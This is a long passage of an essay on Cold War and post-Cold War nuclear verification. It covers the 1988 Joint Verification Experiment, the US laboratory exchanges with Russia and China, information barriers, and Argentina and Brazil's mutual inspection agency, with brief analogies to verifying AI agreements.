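In September 1987, the two teams set off three chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list two of 9 tons, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one of 20 tons, with a magnitude of only 2.7. The larger charge blew out, which probably explains why less of its energy went into the rock. A recording reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Executive Summary* clearly shows a blast of about 10 tons from 255 km away, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived at the same time.

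### The Joint Verification Experiment

Chemical explosions could show how well waves travelled through Kazakhstan, but they were thousands of times smaller than the tests in dispute. In December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to let the United States use the measuring method it preferred on one or two nuclear explosions at the Soviet site. This led to the official Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists observed an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and American scientists observed a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

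The American method, CORRTEX, measures how fast the shock wave from an explosion expands through the surrounding rock. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable at the point of contact. As the wave expands, the working part of the cable gets shorter, and equipment on the surface records the change.

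A bigger explosion drives the wave outwards faster. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an approximate formula for the wave's radius R in metres, at a time t in milliseconds, for an explosion of W kilotons:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t/W^(1/3))^0.475

After one millisecond, the radius of the shock wave is about 14.1 metres for a 100 kt explosion and 15.1 metres for a 150 kt explosion. An error of one metre in the position of the cable can change the estimate by about 50 kt, so the monitors have to survey the hole carefully. They also need to know the type of rock and the arrangement of the bomb and its equipment, because either can distort the result.

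The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX for every test above 50 kt. It said that seismic estimates were too uncertain, commonly citing a factor of two. For a best estimate of 150 kt, each factor gives this 95% range:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, as officials described them | 2 | 75–300 kt |
| Distant seismometers, combining several types of wave | 1.5 | 100–225 kt |
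| Seismometers after calibration of the site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than seismometers once the site had been calibrated. CORRTEX measurements could be used to calibrate the site, after which the monitors could leave.

Seismologists made their own estimates of the yield of the Soviet explosion of 14 September. Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of seismic and hydrodynamic yield determinations*, calculated 113 kt using calibration curves from earlier work. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, got 118 kt from four stations within about 750 km.

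This explosion had a magnitude of 6.1, according to Hansen (1989). The Nevada formula would therefore have put the yield of a legal test at about 490 kt. Even the Semipalatinsk formula gives 158 kt, 40% above Sykes and Ekström's estimate, so a single P-wave magnitude is only a rough guide to yield.

Priestley and colleagues also used a relation from Nevada, but for Lg waves, which travel near the surface and largely avoid the hot rock below. That may be why their estimate was so close to Sykes and Ekström's. The agreement is encouraging but could be partly luck, because the Office of Technology Assessment had warned that the Nevada relation for Lg waves might need adjusting at Semipalatinsk.

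One announced explosion let analysts check how they converted seismic magnitudes into yields and apply any correction to old recordings, though it could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. It also gave Moscow a chance to answer the charge of cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions the argument that a government would never have offered such a calibration if it had broken the limit.

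The same recordings would also help Washington better estimate the power of past Soviet weapons. Taking the measurements carried other security risks. Monitors might spend ten weeks at a test site, where they could watch the preparations. To make sure CORRTEX would work, they had to inspect the outside of the canister holding the bomb, and in some tests this could reveal details of the bomb's design. Their cables could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, and a detailed analysis of that pulse would reveal much about the weapon.

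American engineers designed the CORRTEX equipment to avoid recording this sensitive information, so it worked much like an information barrier. The United States could demand the same of Soviet equipment in Nevada, and decided it could accept Soviet inspectors there. The trade-off between transparency and security was manageable because the inspectors needed only one number, which they could get from a cable in the ground.

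### Did the research lead to the agreement?

The original treaty provided for exchanges of geological data and for calibration explosions, but gave neither country a way to check the yields the other reported. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols for both treaties on 1 June 1990. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kt, either country could now take measurements beside the other's explosion and record it at agreed seismic stations on the other's territory. The Senate approved the treaties unanimously in September, and they came into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test in October, so the United States never used these rights on a Soviet test.

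*The Soviet-American Project*, Amramina and Pilipenko's Russian-language history of the NRDC project, argues that the scientists got stalled negotiations moving and achieved what politicians could not. The order of events gives this claim some support. Moscow approved the private expedition shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss how to verify a test ban, as the Los Angeles Times noted in its 1986 editorial *It's Encouraging*. The scientists also put American instruments less than 100 miles from the test site two years before the official experiment.

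Soviet leaders had stopped testing before the scientists signed their agreement, and the scientists needed the leaders' permission. A Soviet leadership decision, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), is dated 9 July, the day the Americans set up their first station. In it, the leadership accepted a memo from six senior officials, including the foreign minister, the defence minister and the minister responsible for building nuclear weapons, and instructed diplomats to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported the project. The Academy's scientists may have suggested the idea, but they acted with their government's approval.

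Scientific evidence against the charge of Soviet cheating had little immediate effect in Washington. In January 1987, Sykes argued in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields. In February, an official from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told a Senate committee that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150 kt limit. Less than two weeks later, the administration sent Congress its finding of a likely violation.

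Most plausibly, political leaders permitted the research because they already wanted some form of agreement, and the research then made one easier to ratify. The Senate had held back partly because of doubts about measuring Soviet tests. The official experiment addressed those doubts using the method the administration had demanded. The NRDC project probably mattered less to ratification, but it showed early on that Moscow would admit foreign scientists and their instruments.

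There is less evidence that the work created trust between the governments. The 1990 protocols required far more measurement than the 1974 treaty, which suggests that the two countries still did not take each other's word. Personal trust between scientists may have mattered more in the laboratory exchanges that followed the Cold War.

### The problem of undeclared tests

CORRTEX could not detect a secret test, because the host had to announce the explosion in advance and let foreigners drill beside the bomb. The Joint Verification Experiment was therefore the equivalent of checking how a state uses a declared AI facility, and it offered no way to find an undeclared one.

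The *Executive Summary* concludes that distant seismic stations and other national technical means could reliably monitor explosions above 10 kt anywhere in the Soviet Union, even if the Soviets tried to hide them. Monitoring smaller tests would require stations inside the country. The most effective way to hide a test would be to detonate it in a large underground cavity, which could make the signal up to 70 times weaker. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a 70-fold reduction would lower the magnitude of a 5 kt explosion from about 5.0 to 3.1, where it might resemble a large mining blast.

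Khalturin and colleagues later found that industrial blasts were a smaller problem than seismologists had feared. Mining companies usually fire many charges in sequence, which produces a much weaker signal than one well-contained explosion of the same total size. Seismologists could detect only about a hundredth as many chemical explosions as predicted from the amount of explosive used. A country testing in secret would thus have had fewer large industrial signals to hide behind, although some sites still produced them.

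The *Executive Summary* suggests that the countries could use joint measurement against secret tests by starting with a 10 kt limit, building a network of stations designed to monitor explosions of 1 or 2 kt, and lowering the limit as they learned how the network performed. Even then, it finds no convincing evidence that existing methods could identify the smallest hidden tests.

Seismic monitoring also detects only violations that shake the ground. It could not detect an AI training run, just as it could not detect the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union was running in the same years.

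## American laboratories' joint work with Russia and China after the Cold War

A few years after the 1988 explosions, some of the scientists who had measured them were working together on warheads. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and Russia had very little money to collect, store and dismantle thousands of warheads. American and Russian weapons laboratories ran a formal exchange on warhead safety from 1994 to 2005. This exchange faded over several years. The same American laboratories had a smaller arms control exchange with China's weapons designers, which began in 1994 and ended in a spying scandal in 1999. Both programmes kept to unclassified topics, which officials vetted.

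### Warhead safety with Russia

*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the memories of people who ran the exchange with Russia. In December 1992, Russian weapons scientists visiting Los Alamos asked whether the two countries could discuss dismantling warheads. Los Alamos reported this to Washington and got no answer. The laboratories then began with the work the State Department would permit. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, provided $1 million, and by the end of September 1993 the Americans had 40 small projects under way with Russian colleagues.

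The governments moved more slowly than the scientists. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, describes four symposia held between October 1993 and March 1994 while officials prepared to negotiate. The negotiations took only three rounds, which Paul White of Los Alamos attributes to the trust the scientists had already built.

A 1994 agreement between the US and Russian governments covered safety during warhead dismantlement, the physical protection of warheads, and what published material revealed about warhead design. The partners could exchange only unclassified information. Either could mark an item as sensitive, and the other then had to keep it from outsiders. A steering committee of energy and defence officials from both countries had to approve the programme by consensus, and either government could leave on six months'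 notice.

Much of the work was practical. In June 2000, American and Russian engineers met to discuss dismantling warheads in Sarov, the closed town where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. Americans from Lawrence Livermore explained how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive stuck to other parts of a warhead. The Russians replied that the United States "has given us a gift".

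Sandia and VNIIA, a Russian institute with a similar role, each developed a system for monitoring a warhead inside its container, then tested each other's. The Russian military later tested versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the partners also took on more than 36 counterterrorism projects, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*.

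Both sides kept warhead design off limits. When Arkady Brish, a senior Russian weapons engineer, went to lecture at Sandia, his minister told him to explain the broad approaches and leave out the details. A 1996 protocol added cooperation on computing, materials and experiments. Under the rules for this scientific work, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces, the laboratories were to avoid direct applications to warheads.

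The benefits of the joint research were hard to keep separate from weapons work, however. Lev Ryabev, the deputy minister in charge on the Russian side, told Hecker that the joint physics produced no practical solutions for warheads but did help the scientists who looked after them. The US government accepted this because it wanted competent people in charge of the Russian arsenal, an aim that a presidential directive made explicit in March 1996. But it refused to supply fast computers, which the Russians thought the Americans had promised them, and this soured relations for years.

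By 2003, the Americans were cutting the funding and shortening the list of permitted subjects. The partners worried about who would be liable if something went wrong, and Russia wanted a more formal agreement between the governments. Annual meetings replaced contracts, and the exchange lapsed in 2005. Roger Hagengruber, who had started Sandia's side of the work, blamed government officials for wasting money and private companies for exploiting the Russians. He thought this had encouraged the Russian security service to take a harder line.

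Russia also needed the exchange less than before. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, said his institute had joined out of curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were a great help at first. By the early 2000s the institute was better off and cared more about the science, but the Americans were losing interest. Money can give a poor partner a strong reason to behave well, but that reason weakens as the partner's finances recover.

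The monitoring systems were meant to help each country look after its own warheads, and the exchange did not check whether either was obeying a treaty. The laboratories also worked on the separate problem of proving something about a warhead to a foreign inspector.

### A measurement that shows only yes or no

Suppose Russia says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. An American inspector could check this with radiation detectors, but the full readings would also reveal the plutonium's mass, age and exact composition, some of which Russia treated as secret. The scientists had faced a simpler version of this problem in 1988, when they agreed to filter out the part of a bomb's electrical pulse that they did not need to measure its yield.

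In 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative. The project, which ran until 2002, was meant to let the agency check material from dismantled weapons without learning how the weapons worked. In August 2000, Los Alamos demonstrated a working information barrier to Russian visitors.

A barrier for plutonium works roughly like this:

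1. The host puts the sealed container in a shielded chamber with the detectors. The inspector can see the container but not what is in it.
2. One detector measures the energies of the gamma rays. Two forms of plutonium, plutonium-239 and plutonium-240, emit gamma rays at different energies, so a computer can calculate the ratio between them. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240, and the partners can agree on a limit such as 0.1.
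3. A second detector counts neutrons that arrive almost together. Most of these come from plutonium-240 atoms that split on their own, so the count gives the mass of plutonium-240. The computer then uses the ratio from the gamma rays to work out the total mass.
4. The computer compares each result with the agreed limit and turns on a green or a red light. The inspector sees only the lights.
5. The computer loses its data when the power goes off. A separate circuit cuts the power if anyone opens the cabinet or tampers with the software.

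For example, if the detectors measure 120 grams of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.06, the container also holds 120/0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239, for a total of 2,120 grams. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, both lights turn green. They would also turn green for 4 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.03, so the inspector cannot tell the two cases apart.

The partners have to fix the limits beforehand, because an inspector who could change the minimum mass and ask again would halve the range of possible masses each time. Ten questions would narrow the mass down to about a thousandth of the original range.

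The inspector and the host also have to trust the machine. The inspector's engineers could build it with a hidden memory chip or transmitter, and the host's engineers could build it with a secret switch that turns the lights green for a container of scrap metal. The inspector can test the machine on plutonium that is not secret, but a hidden switch might be off during the test. Once the machine has measured a real weapon part, the host will not let the inspector take the machine home to examine it, because it might have kept some of the data.

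One solution is for the host to build several copies of the measuring device and let the inspector choose one at random. If there are ten, she uses one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart before they have been near anything secret. If the host has tampered with one copy, there is a one in ten chance that she uses it. If the host has tampered with more than one, she will take apart at least one of them. This works only if she can recognise tampering, which is much easier with simple circuits than with modern processors.

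Joint design also helps because both teams can look for flaws. The barrier is probably the best technical solution the post-Cold War laboratories found to the trade-off between transparency and security. Engineers have since proposed similar barriers for AI chips.

The governments never used the barrier to verify an agreement, though. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that joint work had laid the technical groundwork for monitoring warheads, but that the measures in force did not cover warhead facilities. Even a perfect barrier can check only the containers that the host brings to it, so a country with a second, secret stock of plutonium could pass every test.

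### Arms control work with China

*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) is an account of the exchange with China by the manager of Sandia's China programmes. The State Department asked for the exchange in July 1994, and the main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The exchange was formally unofficial and scientists did the work, but government committees on both sides supervised them closely. The United States sent China no money, and each country contributed its own people and equipment.

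The largest project was a July 1998 demonstration near Beijing of ways to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault, the material and instruments to measure it. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The techniques were meant to stop theft, which both governments feared.

In August 1997, Americans also ran a workshop in Beijing on how weapons scientists help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, where the academy has its main institutes. The American embassy called the workshop its "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear industry. The exchange therefore gave Washington some view of people it could not otherwise reach, but it did not show what they were building.

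China was more cautious about test data than the Soviet Union had been. In 1996, the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines in both countries, which would help analysts tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help the Americans work out the yields of past tests, as the joint measurements at Semipalatinsk had helped them do for Soviet tests.

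The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that visitors from an American weapons laboratory and the Department of Energy saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. The United States would soon accuse China of using the exchanges to spy, though it had gained useful intelligence from them itself.

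American officials also limited what they shared. In the early 1990s, Chinese scientists asked for help with an old type of permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. They never received that help, apparently in part because the Americans could not decide how much they could say without revealing something about their own weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, considered exchanges with China riskier than those with Russia because China's programme was less advanced and its scientists could learn more from each conversation.

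### The Cox Report

In 1999, a select committee of the House of Representatives chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing design information on American nuclear warheads. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes at length the committee's charges about the laboratory exchanges. The committee said that senior managers of the Chinese academy had made at least two trips to American weapons laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence". It also said that visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions, which helped China identify people to target. According to the committee, Chinese scientists had misled their hosts about their aims, and the American government had never properly weighed the risks of such visits against the benefits.

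Di Capua worked at Livermore, one of the laboratories involved. He replied that everyone who set up the exchange had known about the risk from the start and acted to control it, and that the committee did not discuss these controls. Officials approved subjects in advance and checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors. The laboratories decided which areas the visitors could enter and told American staff what to do if a visitor asked a sensitive question.

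The two accounts partly address different questions. The committee's passages on the exchange show that China had opportunities to spy, as it would in any exchange, but they identify no secret that China obtained through it. Di Capua shows that there were controls, but not that nothing got past them, and his own laboratory had an interest in defending the programme. Later academic reviews found that much of the evidence in the committee's report was weak. Based on public information, the exchange itself seems unlikely to have been an important route for weapons secrets.

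The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the best-known prosecution of the period. It collapsed, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Lee was an American employee of the laboratory, not a Chinese visitor, so his case also provides little evidence of how well the exchange kept its secrets.

The exchange nevertheless ended. In 2014, about fifteen years later, Nextgov reported a proposal by the physicist Hui Zhang to revive it, starting with less sensitive work that would help both countries.

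The Russian exchange lasted much longer than the Chinese one because it started with people who had known each other since 1988 and with a problem that worried both governments, poorly guarded Soviet warheads. It also helped that the two arsenals were roughly equal. Olga Vorontsova, who worked at the Russian laboratory in Sarov, told Hecker that the early contacts had reassured the Russians that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. China's partners in Washington had fewer such arguments when Congress turned against them.

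The threat of losing a joint programme deters cheating only if honest behaviour is likely to preserve the programme. If an unproven accusation could end it, a government has less to lose by cheating and more reason to take what it can while the visits last.

### Grants for former weapons scientists

American and European officials also worried that Russian scientists might take their skills elsewhere. In 1992, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to give weapons scientists civilian work. Hollon's *From Russia, with Labs* describes how the centre coordinated Russian research with Western organisations and helped bring Russian discoveries to market. In 17 years it funded more than 2,700 projects with over $850 million in grants, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest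 Advocates*. In August 2010, Russia announced that it would withdraw from the centre.

A committee of the National Academies concluded in 1996 that the center had met its main goal of providing civilian work. That finding does not show what the scientists would have done without the work. The committee also warned that the center could not stop determined espionage by itself, and that "one or two 'Klaus Fuchs's'" could do damage. Fuchs was the physicist who gave the Soviet Union American bomb secrets.

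Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, came closer to testing the effect of the grants. They asked 602 physicists, biologists and chemists whether they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The summary of Ball's December 2004 lecture, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that the scientists came from 20 institutes, and that half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied.

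Among scientists with a Western grant, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those without one. The summary gives 21% for the whole sample, which does not quite fit, because two groups of equal size would average 18.5%. The 13-point gap between the groups is still large. In a simple random sample, the margin of error would put the gap between about 7 and 19 percentage points, but the real uncertainty is larger because the scientists came from only 20 institutes.

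The grants may not have caused the whole gap. Scientists who win Western grants probably have better contacts and better prospects at home, and might be less tempted by a job in Iran even without the money. But Ball and Gerber's 2005 conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants made no difference to scientists' willingness to go. If the gap only reflected which scientists win grants, Russian grants should have shown a similar pattern. Western money, or the contacts that came with it, seems to have had an effect of its own.

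The survey left out an important group, the nuclear weapons laboratories that had worked with the Americans, because Russia's atomic energy ministry did not let the researchers into its institutes. The survey's funding also came from the programme it was meant to evaluate, the State Department's programme for the center.

Scientists who tell a stranger they would consider a job may never apply for it, and those who plan to leave have good reason to say they wouldn't. The job might also be harmless, since the question covered work in a scientist's own field and did not mention weapons. Iran and Syria did hire Russian experts on chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s, but apparently only a few.

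Even if the grants worked exactly as Ball and Gerber believed, they did not address the danger of a secret programme run by the scientists' own government. Ball and Gerber's respondents had a strong sense of national duty and generally put Russia's interests above their own. A physicist who would never work for North Korea might still do secret work for Moscow, and a Western grant would give him little reason to refuse.

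## Argentina and Brazil: from secret enrichment to mutual inspection

In the 1980s, the governments of Argentina and Brazil each ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. By the end of 1991 they had agreed to let each other's inspectors into their nuclear plants.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily. Most power reactors need uranium with a few per cent uranium-235, while bombs need about 90%. The same technology can produce both.

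Much of the evidence about why the two countries changed course comes from *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015), the transcript of a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. Retired officials from both countries answered historians' questions with declassified documents in front of them. The editors warn that the officials tended to make the process sound smoother than the documents show, partly because both governments use the success story to resist stricter inspections from abroad.

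### A cooperation agreement and two secret programmes

Military governments ran Argentina and Brazil in the late 1970s, and each had plans for war with the other. From 1967 to 1979 the two countries argued over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil was building with Paraguay just upstream of the Argentine border. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both thought the treaty was unfair because it let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs.

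In 1977, the American congressman Paul Findley suggested that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. The Argentines were interested, but Brazil's foreign ministry immediately rejected the idea.

The two governments settled the dam dispute in October 1979. In May 1980, João Figueiredo made the first visit to Argentina by a Brazilian president since 1935 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the Argentine president, Jorge Videla. The two nuclear industries were soon planning joint projects, such as using Brazilian engineering skills on Argentina's Atucha II reactor.

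Argentina had approved a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, two years before the agreement, and kept working on it for three years afterwards. Brazil started its own secret programme in 1979. Its army, navy and air force had separate laboratories, and they bought enriched uranium from China and centrifuge parts in Europe. For several years, the two countries cooperated openly on nuclear energy while each hid its most sensitive work.

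Argentina announced the Pilcaniyeu plant in November 1983, weeks before its military government handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Before the announcement, it sent a letter to Figueiredo, who replied with congratulations. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat then working for Brazil's National Security Council, told the Rio meeting that the news came as a surprise.

A staff member at Brazil's embassy in Buenos Aires examined the electricity supply of Argentina's enrichment plant and concluded that it was too small to run the compressors for enrichment on a significant scale. This reassured Brazilian officials that Argentina was not about to make a bomb. Brazil's nuclear establishment still sped up its own enrichment work, which it kept secret for almost four more years.

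### The presidents' visits

In 1985, Alfonsín proposed that the two countries inspect each other's facilities. Brazil, which had just returned to civilian rule under José Sarney, replied that the subject was sensitive. That September, a Brazilian newspaper quoted a senior army general in favour of building nuclear weapons. In October, Argentina reported that a Brazilian military aircraft had twice left its course to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

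The presidents met the next month near the Itaipu dam and visited it together as a sign that the old dispute was over. At the Rio meeting, an Argentine participant credited Alfonsín with the idea, and a Brazilian credited Sarney. Argentina wanted the presidents' declaration to mention "bilateral safeguards", meaning inspections of each other's nuclear material, but Brazil agreed only to a joint working group.

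In August 1986, the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* revealed deep shafts at Cachimbo, a Brazilian air force site in the Amazon region, and reported that they were for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina that the shafts were for radioactive waste. Castro Neves later confirmed that the air force minister had proposed a nuclear explosion for March 1985, just before the return to civilian rule. The minister admitted in his memorandum that Brazil lacked the means, and President Figueiredo dismissed the idea as madness.

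Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, writes that Brazil kept denying the existence of the Cachimbo test site until 1990, and that Argentina already knew about it, although Brazil had never officially told it. Alfonsín's government chose not to make an issue of the site because relations were going well.

Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987 with about a hundred people. In September he sent a personal envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín that Brazil could now enrich uranium too, before announcing it publicly. Alfonsín toured the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar in April 1988. That November the two presidents visited Ezeiza, where Argentina had been building a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

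The presidents' visits showed a willingness to be open but proved little. Roberto Ornstein, who handled international affairs at Argentina's nuclear energy commission, recalled that the presidents and many of their companions had trouble following the technical explanations. Technicians from both countries also visited each other's plants. Ornstein said they could generally go anywhere, though the hosts withheld commercially valuable manufacturing details.

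Argentina and Brazil had less to fear from openness than the states in most of the cases Coe and Vaynman describe. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission did worry that one visit would lead to demands for more. But Castro Neves remembered a concern that opening Aramar would show Brazil's plant to be worse than Argentina's.

### How the joint inspection agency works

In November 1990, Presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil agreed to set up a common system for checking all their nuclear activities. On 18 July 1991 they signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). *Regional Arrangements Nuclear Weapon Free Zones and ABACC* (2004) records that the treaty took effect on 12 December. That month the two countries and ABACC also signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which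 brought in inspectors from outside the region.

ABACC sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine facilities and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. According to the news agency IPS, Brazilians made 58 visits to Argentine facilities in 2009 and Argentines made 60 visits to Brazil, slightly more than one a week in each direction. ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro, also chooses the inspectors and evaluates their results, according to NTI.

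The work resembles an audit of a warehouse. Each facility declares how much nuclear material it has, in what form, and how much enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with what they can count, weigh and sample. They then calculate the material unaccounted for:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. It should have 1,100 kg left. If the inspectors find 1,088 kg, 12 kg is unaccounted for. But if their measurements could be wrong by 20 kg in total, they cannot tell whether someone removed the 12 kg or it was there all along. These figures are invented, but any plant that handles large quantities has this problem. Surveillance cameras can help by showing whether anyone moved material between inspections.

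A Brazilian inspector who finds uranium missing from an Argentine plant has no national reason to keep quiet about it, and probably knows from work at home how such a plant operates. Other countries might still suspect the two neighbours of covering for each other, but the IAEA's inspectors give those countries some protection against that.

ABACC's accounts are based on what each country declares. If a country mined uranium without recording it and enriched it at a hidden plant, the accounts could still balance. Inspectors in Iraq missed undeclared sites while checking the declared ones. An audit of nuclear material also would not have revealed the shafts at Cachimbo, which were empty, and it would not reveal calculations or tests of weapon parts that use no nuclear material.

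Inspectors may not see everything, even at a declared plant. Spektor reports that when Brazil opened an industrial enrichment centre at Resende in 2004, it refused to let inspectors see the centrifuges, citing the risk of industrial espionage. Inspectors can still account for the material at such a plant by measuring what goes in and comes out, but hiding the centrifuges makes an unusual arrangement of them harder to notice.

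Argentina and Brazil have also refused to sign the Additional Protocol, an agreement that would give the IAEA wider access to their facilities. Some Argentines oppose signing it because they fear it would make ABACC redundant and leave Argentina with no way to look into Brazil's programme.

### Why the rivals opened their plants

ABACC's own staff give scientific and technical cooperation much of the credit for the agency's creation. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) traces the agency to confidence-building and cooperation on peaceful nuclear energy. The heads of the two nuclear commissions in the late 1970s already knew each other from the IAEA, and Ornstein thought their friendship had helped produce the 1980 agreement. Spektor adds that many of the scientists had trained in Europe or the United States and that none seems to have seriously thought the other country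 was about to build a bomb.

These contacts probably kept suspicion low, but Spektor calls the evidence for some of them anecdotal, and Ornstein himself did not think they were decisive. The most ambitious plan for joint research came late and failed. In November 1988, the two countries agreed to develop a fast breeder reactor, a type that can produce more fuel than it uses. The engineers planned to spend ten years designing it before building a prototype. Budgets shrank, neither government made the project a priority, and it gradually ended, but mutual inspection went ahead without it.

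The return to civilian rule also helps to explain the inspections, though not the 1980 agreement, which two military presidents signed. Alfonsín and Sarney both wanted more control over their armed forces, and publicly opening secret plants was one way to assert it. Brazil's military kept more of its influence than Argentina's, which had lost the Falklands War in 1982, and this may be why Brazil moved more slowly.

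Both countries were also in economic crisis. Inflation and debt made large nuclear programmes hard to afford, and Menem and Collor wanted foreign investors, who might stay away if they suspected a bomb programme. A shortage of money gives a country good reason to build less, but it doesn't explain why the country would invite its neighbour to inspect, unless the invitation also brings some benefit from outside.

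That benefit was protection from foreign pressure, which seems to me the explanation that best fits the choice of partner.

 

The United States passed a law in 1978 that cut off nuclear exports to countries refusing full inspection, and it had already suspended fuel supplies for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru. According to Americas Quarterly (2015), Argentina and Brazil considered American efforts to deny them technology more threatening than each other's nuclear programmes. By inspecting each other, they could address foreign suspicions while staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Argentina joined only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

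American pressure had mixed effects. It gave Argentina and Brazil a common opponent, but Argentine officials cited the loss of American fuel as their reason for building the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in secret. The United States also encouraged mutual inspection and at times helped pay to train the two countries' experts.

Equal progress also made agreement easier. Ricupero compared Brazil's 1987 announcement to tying a football match. Brazilian officials had disliked negotiating from behind, but now that the two countries were level, they could accept a freeze. Mallea and colleagues report that participants from both countries saw parity as important.

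All these explanations depend on how little the two countries feared each other's bomb. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concludes that their rivalry was political and never became nuclear. Some historians think instead that each country developed its technology partly as insurance against the other. The officials' recollections of reacting calmly to Pilcaniyeu and Cachimbo support the Birmingham view, but they may remember being calmer than they were because nothing went wrong.

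### What a pair of AI rivals would have

The United States and China have some of the scientific contact that Argentina and Brazil had, and their AI companies may be close enough in ability for an agreement between equals. But they lack most of the other conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil agree. Neither has new civilian leaders trying to take a secret programme away from the army, and both can afford to keep developing AI. Argentina and Brazil also resisted American pressure together, whereas China resents limits that the United States itself has placed on its access to advanced chips.

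The United States and China also have more reason to fear each other's progress than Argentina and Brazil did. A Brazilian diplomat could conclude from Pilcaniyeu's power supply that an Argentine bomb was far off. An American or Chinese official who believes that a few months' lead could be decisive would be less reassured by a similar estimate for a data centre.

Two middle-sized countries that depended on foreign chips would be a closer match to Argentina and Brazil. They might prefer inspecting each other to admitting inspectors from a great power, especially if mutual inspection helped them keep buying chips.

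The order of events also matters for any plan that starts with joint research. Technical cooperation came first in South America, and both secret programmes continued alongside it. Brazil's 1988 constitution then limited nuclear energy to peaceful uses, Collor publicly closed a shaft at Cachimbo in September 1990, and regular inspections followed the 1991 treaty. The inspectors were therefore checking a decision both governments had already made not to seek a bomb. Neither country had to give up enrichment, and Brazil later expanded its own to an industrial scale under inspection.

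## Secret weapons programmes that ran alongside cooperation: the Soviet Union and Iraq

Argentina and Brazil had decided against the bomb before their joint inspections began, but the Soviet Union and Iraq joined treaties against weapons that they kept trying to build. The Soviet government expanded a biological weapons programme that it had promised not to have. Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium while international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared.

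### A weapons programme in a civilian organisation

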